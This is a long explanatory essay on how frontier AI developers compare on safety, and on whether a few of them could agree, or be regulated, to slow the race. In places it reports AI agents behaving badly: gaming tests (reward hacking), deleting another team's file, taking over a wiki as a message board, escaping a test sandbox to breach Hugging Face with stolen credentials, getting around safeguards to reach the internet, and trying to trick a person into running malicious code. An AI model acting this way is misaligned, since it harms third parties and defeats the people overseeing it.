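OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal, which suggests it matters which company is ahead. Failing to predict the leader matters little if all the developers would handle a dangerous model in much the same way, but a wrong guess could be very harmful if one of them is several times as likely as another to cause a disaster. Outsiders can't measure those chances directly, but they can compare what the companies publish, how they test their models and how the models behave.

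### How reviewers grade the developers

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine developers, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

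| Developer | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D−) | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 (D−) | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 (F) | F | F | F |
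| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F |

The grades of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the three companies with a claim to lead in late 2026, are within 0.65 points of one another. xAI's grade is almost 1.4 points below Google's, and xAI had the top model on Arena as recently as February 2025. Judging by these grades, it matters only moderately which of the three leaders wins, but it matters a good deal whether an outsider overtakes them. All nine companies graded did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable AI.

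The small gaps between the top scores may not mean much. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is larger than the disagreement among reviewers. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. This may be partly because careful companies are more willing to answer, but answering is also one of the 37 indicators, so it earns credit directly.

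A developer that took good precautions but published little would therefore score badly, which probably lowers the scores of the three Chinese companies. None of them had published a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute attributes their scores largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own choices.

Even a company that publishes a lot can leave out important information. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before the public did. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the index's scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

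The order can also change quickly. In about six months, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Someone who supports a developer today because it is careful is also assuming it will still be careful when it leads.

### How often their agents cheat

Testing the models avoids relying on what companies disclose. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, where an AI agent gets a good score through a loophole instead of doing the job. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and each variant runs five times. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

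| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open-weight models near the bottom include some from the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot and the American chipmaker Nvidia, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

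These differences are far wider than those in the safety index, but many are between models from the same company. Google's rates range from 8 percent to almost 63 percent. Anthropic's fell from 14.1 percent with Opus 5 to 4.1 percent with Opus 5.5. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its true rate could be close to OpenAI's or to the rate of Google's best model.

An earlier test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, compared 13 models from four developers and found reward hacking rates from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Both tests place an Anthropic model near the top and a Chinese open-weight model near the bottom, but the order depends on the kind of safety tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent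 reads.

The wording of a task can matter more than which company built the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) reports that 21 of 22 models cheated on cybersecurity problems under the original instructions. The overall cheating rate fell from 33 percent to 8.5 percent when the testers listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, though four models cheated more under stricter wording.

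Some apparent cheating may also be a reasonable reading of a vague request. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) gave OpenAI's Astra a test of "your ability" to play chess, and the model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability", the model used the program in none of five attempts.

A low average rate doesn't rule out serious incidents either. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In August the institute described unauthorised actions by agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). Those models were older than the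 ones at the top of Gray Swan's table, so the companies may since have fixed some of the causes.

None of these tests can show how a company would behave with a year's lead and no serious rival. The best available evidence of that is what the company's own rules require and who can change them.

### What the companies have promised, and who controls them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have one. The Future of Life Institute found that these frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

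Anthropic commits to outside audits but describes its danger thresholds in words rather than numbers, which leaves room to argue about whether a model has crossed one. OpenAI's leaders can override the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. Meta has no mechanism for auditing its framework. xAI has thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions. Mistral and the three Chinese companies have no full framework to compare.

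Where a company's leaders can set aside its rules, it matters who they are and who can replace them. Anthropic's control structure became unusually explicit when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Public shareholders get one vote per share and can't outvote the founders, even together. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, but *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out from the company's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

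Anthropic's suppliers also bought shares in the company. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale, including about $10 billion from Google, also a competitor, and $1 billion from Broadcom, which sells it computing equipment. Both suppliers earn more if Anthropic buys more computing, but neither can outvote the founders.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces parts of this arrangement to other technology companies. Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Google's founders control its parent company, Alphabet, in a similar way. The character of a few people matters more under founder control because they can resist shareholders who want the company to be less careful as well as those who want it to be more careful.

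### The argument for a careful leader

Some conclude that careful people should build frontier AI themselves and try to win. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, a careful developer in the lead is better than a careless one. A developer that stayed out would have no models to study and little influence on its rivals. Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which the company shows that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, so that companies start to compete on safety.

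The argument holds only if rivals copy good practice, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google published theirs within eight months. But the Future of Life Institute notes that companies published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, so the progress is partly due to the law. At least four of the nine developers still haven't published one. The low cheating rates of OpenAI's models are weak evidence of a race to the top, because customers want agents that do the job properly and would reward low cheating rates anyway.

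Amodei's latest test of the idea began in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably to Amodei's proposals. At the end of November, OpenAI joined the call for a slower pace but gave no specifics, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

Bad practices also spread between developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if a model neared a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Reviewers for the safety index called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a durable replacement.

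The careful developer must also be able to use its lead to proceed more cautiously. Anthropic's filing is discouraging, because Mowshowitz reads it to mean that the company will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. He also finds that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Yet in late November it delayed training its next model over safety concerns, so a developer with strong sales can accept at least some delay on its own.

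Finally, the developer has to stay careful as it grows. In January 2026, months before the listing, Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* predicted that going public would weaken Anthropic's governance, and accused the company of watering down safety bills. The founders' majority has so far prevented the most obvious threat to that governance, a takeover by shareholders who want faster profits. But Anthropic gave up its strongest pause commitment before it had any public shareholders. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in the filing.

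Anthropic's record on military work is equally mixed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses, and all four gradually lifted their bans. But Anthropic accepted losing its Pentagon work rather than drop its last two limits.

### The argument that incentives matter more

Critics of the race to the top think this pattern is what anyone should expect from companies under commercial pressure. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei probably means what he writes and is more conscientious than his rivals. But he thinks this makes little difference, because competition among a handful of companies for customers and investors will distort good intentions in predictable ways. As evidence, he points out that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

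Karpf applies the same reasoning to the outside evaluators. Banks tolerate supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can fine them. He argues that Anthropic's evaluators would work beside people who earn far more, and that many would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, adds that many of the evaluators already share funders, board members and former employers with one another and with the industry.

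Four companies with very different leaders all retreated from their pause promises, which this argument explains better than any account based on individual executives. It explains the remaining differences between companies less well. xAI faces the same market as Anthropic, yet reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Models competing for customers also behaved differently, with Grok 4.7 cheating in half of its runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in fewer than one in a hundred.

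A company's identity seems to matter most for precautions that are cheap or that customers value, such as testing, disclosure and reliable agents. It has mattered much less for stopping work while rivals continue, which is the most expensive precaution and probably the most important in a crisis. Supporters who see a company test and disclose could easily overestimate its willingness to stop.

### Backing a favourite or backing a rule

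Governments, investors and researchers can try to help the developer they consider safest or push for a rule that applies to every developer. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when each approach works better.

Suppose A, B and C are equally likely to lead. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if A leads, 10 percent if B does and 15 percent if C does, so the average is 10 percent. Backing a company raises its chance of leading by 15 percentage points, taken equally from the other two. The overall risk then falls by

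0.15 × (average risk of the two rivals − risk of the favourite).

Backing A lowers the risk by 0.15 × (12.5 − 5), or 1.1 points. Backing B doesn't change it, and backing C by mistake raises it by 1.1 points. A rule that cuts each company's risk by a fifth lowers the average risk by 2 points, from 10 percent to 8, without anyone having to pick a company.

The result depends on how much the companies differ and how well the supporter can judge them. In the table's third column, the supporter has a two in three chance of choosing the safest company and a one in six chance of choosing each of the other two.

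| Risk if A, B or C leads | Gain from backing A, known to be safest | Gain from backing a likely favourite | Gain from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, 10%, 11% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 2 points |
| 5%, 10%, 15% | 1.1 points | 0.6 points | 2 points |
| 1%, 10%, 19% | 2.0 points | 1.0 points | 2 points |

Choosing at random gains nothing on average in any row. Backing the favourite matches the rule only when the companies differ enormously and the supporter is certain which is safest. The published grades suggest that the three current leaders are closer to the first or second row, although nobody knows how a grade translates into a chance of catastrophe.

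The rule does better partly because it works everywhere in the example. If C is in a country that doesn't adopt it, the gain in the middle row falls from 2 points to 1, slightly less than the gain from backing A with certainty. A badly written rule could do even less. One real proposal is strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm its AI causes even if the developer wasn't careless. It would apply to whichever company was ahead. But Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers to compete with their own customers.

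Predicting the leader matters more for people who want to make one company safer from the inside. Suppose a group of safety researchers could halve the risk at whichever developer they joined. They would lower the risk by an average of 5 points if that developer went on to lead, and by nothing otherwise. To beat the rule's 2 points, they need more than a 40 percent chance of joining the future leader. Choosing at random among three equal contenders gives them 33 percent. In the recent Arena record, the company with the top model was usually still first three months later but rarely six months later, and changing how a company trains its models probably takes longer than that.

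## Whether a few rivals can agree to slow down

Developers could agree on a rule that binds them all without a government imposing it. This would remove the excuse that nobody can risk pausing alone. People who favour a concentrated frontier think three companies could reach such an agreement but ten probably couldn't. The leading developers first seriously tested this idea in 2026.

### Why a small number should help

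Economists study agreements between rivals mostly through price-fixing. In the standard model, n equal firms sell the same product and set their prices each period. If they all keep the price high, they earn a total profit of Π per period and each gets Π/n. A firm that secretly charges slightly less takes all the customers and earns all of Π, but only for one period, because the others then cut their prices to cost and no firm makes a profit again.

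Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives next period, so a patient firm has a δ close to 1. Keeping the agreement forever is worth (Π/n) / (1 − δ) to each firm, and breaking it is worth Π. The agreement therefore holds if

(Π/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ Π, which is the same as δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The minimum δ is 0.5 for two firms, 0.67 for three, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. A firm that cheats triples its profit for one period in a group of three and multiplies it by ten in a group of ten, so larger groups need more patient members.

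These hurdles are low if rivals notice a breach and respond quickly, because a period in the model is the time they take to do so. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar that arrives in a month is worth more than 99 cents today, which is enough for a hundred firms to keep their agreement. If the response takes two years, the dollar is worth 83 cents, which is enough for three firms but not for ten. Having few firms therefore helps most when breaches are hard to see.

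Unequal firms find it harder to agree. A firm with a share s of the profits needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so a small firm needs a higher δ because it has more to gain by cheating. Google had only 9 percent of business spending on API access in Menlo's 2026 estimates. If profits followed that spending, Google would need a δ of 0.91, slightly more than the 0.90 that each of ten equal firms would need. Counting only three leading developers can therefore make cooperation look easier than it is.

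### How pacing differs from pricing

In the model, firms can see a breach and punish it, and no outsider can take their customers. These conditions are harder to meet in a pacing agreement. A company can't see what a rival is training the way it can look up the rival's prices. It can punish a breach only by racing again, which also raises its own risk of a catastrophe, so it may prefer to overlook a small breach. An outsider may also gain more by ignoring a pacing agreement than by undercutting a price agreement, since it could take the lead rather than just some sales.

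A price cut also does no lasting damage to a rival that can match it, whereas a secret training run might put a developer permanently ahead. Suppose a breach has a probability w of winning the whole market for good, and otherwise ends in the usual punishment. The condition then becomes

δ × (1 − w) ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Even perfectly patient developers, with a δ of 1, would break the agreement if w were above one half with two developers, one third with three, or one tenth with ten. Smaller groups can tolerate more temptation, but no group can keep the agreement if its members expect the first company to automate AI research to win everything.

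Unlike a firm that breaks a price-fixing agreement by cutting its prices, a developer that cheats by racing endangers itself as well as everyone else. That danger should make a repeated agreement somewhat easier to keep, although it wasn't enough to stop developers from racing in the one-shot race models.

### From the Hugging Face breach to the September essay

Earlier appeals had achieved very little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every developer to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no developer paused, as Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

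In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and could prove it. Anthropic was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that turned this worry into alarm across the industry. It had been testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on cybersecurity problems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how the models escaped the closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to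 the test.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to the test. OpenAI then shut down the prototype, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the pause covered only parts of frontier model development. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra in early September.

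A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing down later, but didn't ask any company to slow down. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

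In early September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer understood its models well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, responded to the calls for restraint by saying that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

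Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
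- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination in the second step would need government help for legal reasons.

Amodei's rivals answered within hours. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed an hour later, Altman at 12.30 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at 7 p.m., though he added that the details still needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

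Altman promised that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four people could speak for the leading American developers, and all four had endorsed a slower pace by the end of a Saturday. This is fairly good evidence that a small group can quickly start talking, but none of the four had accepted a limit that also applied to the others.

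### What Anthropic and OpenAI did in November

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models again in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Anthropic said no security incident had prompted the decision.

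The delay is at least six weeks, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the announcement covers only pre-training, so Anthropic can presumably keep improving its existing models through later stages of training and may lose less than six weeks of progress.

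Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent that day. One day's price change could have many causes, but it is at least weak evidence against the idea that investors punish any developer that slows down.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit. It is small because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new model would make them 20 percent faster, the wait sets them back less than three days, and if it would make them twice as fast, a week at the new pace.

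Amodei (2026) announced these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants developers to slow down enough to steer it. This aim is narrower than the one Anthropic described in June, when it was prepared to consider a temporary pause if others joined in.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, later the same day. It wants evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and it wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. OpenAI also defends commercial competition, arguing that it drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. That is a fair criticism of a limit without a number,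 though OpenAI did suggest how to measure the limit.

### What exactly to limit

Pachocki suggested pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He published OpenAI's figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

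Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values loss as a research tool but sees problems with using it as a limit. It doesn't register what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of his examples, with capability measured on Anthropic's index:

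| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also objects that, once the limit existed, developers could change the figure by adjusting the training or the format of the test. They would also have a reason to move their effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' figures fall but not the figures themselves, and a common limit of 0.85 would mean something different at each company.

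Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combined measure would be harder to cheat, but the developers would have more to disagree about than in a price agreement, which needs only one number that everyone understands.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose instead limiting how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They expect companies to relabel their work to get around the limit, so they would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. They reject the safest definition, which would count everything a developer does, because it would leave no exempt computing power for safety research and because serving outside customers spreads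 power and information more widely.

### The lawsuit against the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this lowers the value of a subscription.

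Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work as confirmation. They cite Amodei's request for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They also cite Altman's reply that OpenAI needn't wait for a waiver as evidence that the companies went ahead anyway.

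The complaint doesn't claim that the safety concerns are fake. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs object to private companies settling the matter among themselves, but not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. The court doesn't seem to have made any significant ruling by early December.

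The plaintiffs' case that the companies held talks looks stronger than their case that the companies reached an agreement. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but that doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Harm is also hard to show, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released better models during the autumn. The plaintiffs would have to argue that, without an agreement, those models would have been even better or arrived sooner.

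A real pacing agreement would be much easier to challenge under antitrust law. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output.

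Even if a court did weigh benefits and harms, it might not count safety as a benefit. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more sympathetic in a case about AI, because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

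He shows how the legal risk depends on the design, using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses work on it, and the others pause work on similar models until the problem is solved. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the companies have a reasonable defence. A formal agreement among the companies carries the most legal risk.

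The law therefore works against the repeated-game condition, because the monitoring and penalties that make an agreement likely to last also make it easy to prove in court. The November announcements avoid this problem because Anthropic and OpenAI each acted separately. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would also avoid it because each developer would adopt the limits individually. But a company that has made no promise to its rivals can reverse its decision at any time.

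### Whether the law should make an exception

The case for an antitrust exception is that fear of lawsuits discourages even legal cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the work that could suffer. He wants a narrow mechanism with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. A March 2026 Lawfare article made a shorter version of the argument and proposed that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state in published guidance that they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research rather than condemn it outright.

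Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) oppose a formal exemption. One says industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another expects Congress to write a clumsy law, and a third would rather have the government regulate AI directly. The most common view is that existing law is adequate if the agencies provide guidance, for example by answering a company's questions about a specific plan in advance. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and doesn't count their answers, so this is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

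Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman said he was willing to start without one, which does suggest that developers can do a good deal under existing law, but the subscribers sued four days later.

The main weakness of guidance, as that lawsuit shows, is that the agencies can say what they themselves will prosecute but can't stop private customers from suing. Felstead notes that state attorneys general aren't bound by federal enforcement decisions either. Guidance might persuade a judge, but it wouldn't have prevented *Buist*. A law that required developers to stop at certain thresholds would solve the problem more completely, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. President Trump rejected the industry's calls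 for regulation in September.

A broad antitrust exemption seems hard to justify when the companies haven't agreed on what they would do with it. The German carmakers who agreed to keep their exhaust-cleaning tanks small show how easily technical cooperation can harm the public. A narrow exemption looks more reasonable, especially if it covers only published limits that an independent auditor checks and excludes agreements about prices or customers.

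### Who has committed to what

By early December the four companies in the lawsuit had gone very different distances:

| Developer | What it has done | What it has promised or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Begun working with embedded evaluators; delayed pre-training | To wait 14 days before using new frontier models in capability research |
| OpenAI | Paused or delayed some training twice, after incidents | To take in evaluators; limits on capability, without figures |
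| Google DeepMind | Worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on safety | General support for pacing |
| SpaceXAI | No slowdown reported | General support for pacing |

In June, Anthropic said a credible pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Nothing announced since comes close to meeting this standard. Anthropic's own delay doesn't depend on what other developers do, and no company would face a penalty for changing its mind.

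Verification has made the most progress, but it is still weak. When METR studied Anthropic, the company could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Those same developers would need to check whether a pacing agreement was being followed.

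Verification is still possible. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and an evaluator could certify that a training run hadn't started without revealing trade secrets. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator, and would want an evaluator inside every company. OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators is a useful step, but Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has complained that OpenAI has also tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

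A developer can also break an agreement without knowing it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took days to connect the attack to its own agents. An evaluator who relies on the developer's records might miss the violation too.

Having only a few developers made the September talks easier but did little to solve the harder problems. Even two companies would still need to define capability, inspect each other's training and stay within the law. An agreed measure of capability or a trusted inspector would help much more than removing the fourth or fifth developer from the talks.

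### Developers outside the agreement

The group that would have to agree is also larger than the group that has been talking. Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, which he says is rarely more than six to twelve months. If they slowed down any more than that, Chinese developers that hadn't slowed down would pull ahead.

This lead limits how long the American developers can delay their models without falling behind. Suppose they are nine months ahead and the Chinese developers keep their pace. A complete stop would use up the lead in nine months, half speed would use it up in 18 months, and three-quarter speed in 36. Each option delays the American models by the same nine months in total, but spreading the slowdown out gives researchers longer to study each generation of models.

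The budget could be somewhat larger in practice. Followers learn from the methods leaders publish and train on answers from the leaders' models, so they would probably slow down too if the leaders did. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

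Open-weight models limit what an agreement to slow down can achieve, just as they limit the benefit of having fewer developers. The agreement could contain a dangerous ability only until someone outside it published a model with that ability.

Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two. By his own estimate of the lead, American companies acting alone could slow down for a year at most, and that would use up their whole lead. Any further delay would require China to slow down too. He thinks the two governments could most easily agree to ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to negotiate, and a speed limit on self-improving AI, the only one of the three measures designed to gain time, would be the hardest.

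## Whether regulators can oversee a few developers better than many

Developers can withdraw most of the promises they made in 2026 at any time. A law could make those promises binding, but only if someone outside the companies knew enough to notice a breach. People who prefer a concentrated frontier argue that a government could enforce such a law on three or four developers but not on dozens.

### How far a fixed staff stretches

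Every developer has its own training methods, data centres and ways of monitoring its models, so a regulator needs a separate team of experts for each one. An agency with 100 evaluators can assign 25 to each of four developers, but only two or three to each of forty.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people studying Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. That was enough to study one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

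Suppose a regulator wanted a review of that size every quarter in each of four areas of risk. One team could do about four eleven-week reviews a year, enough to cover one area, so the regulator would need four teams, or ten people in all, for each developer. A staff of 100 could cover ten developers but not forty.

Having fewer developers helps a regulator less than it might seem, because a regulator doesn't have to treat all developers alike. Light checks may be enough for the many that aren't trying to build the most capable model. Mergers also save evaluators little work if the merged companies keep all their models and data centres.

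A regulator could charge each developer a fee and use the money to hire more staff as the industry grows. The number of people who can do the work is probably a tighter limit than funding, and most of them could earn more at a developer.

Officials can oversee thousands of businesses when the checks are cheap and standard. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Kahn (2026) points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its many rules for them. He is arguing that regulation doesn't destroy competition, but his example also suggests that the staffing problem would shrink if testing an AI model became as routine as inspecting a kitchen.

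### What a regulator learns from rivals

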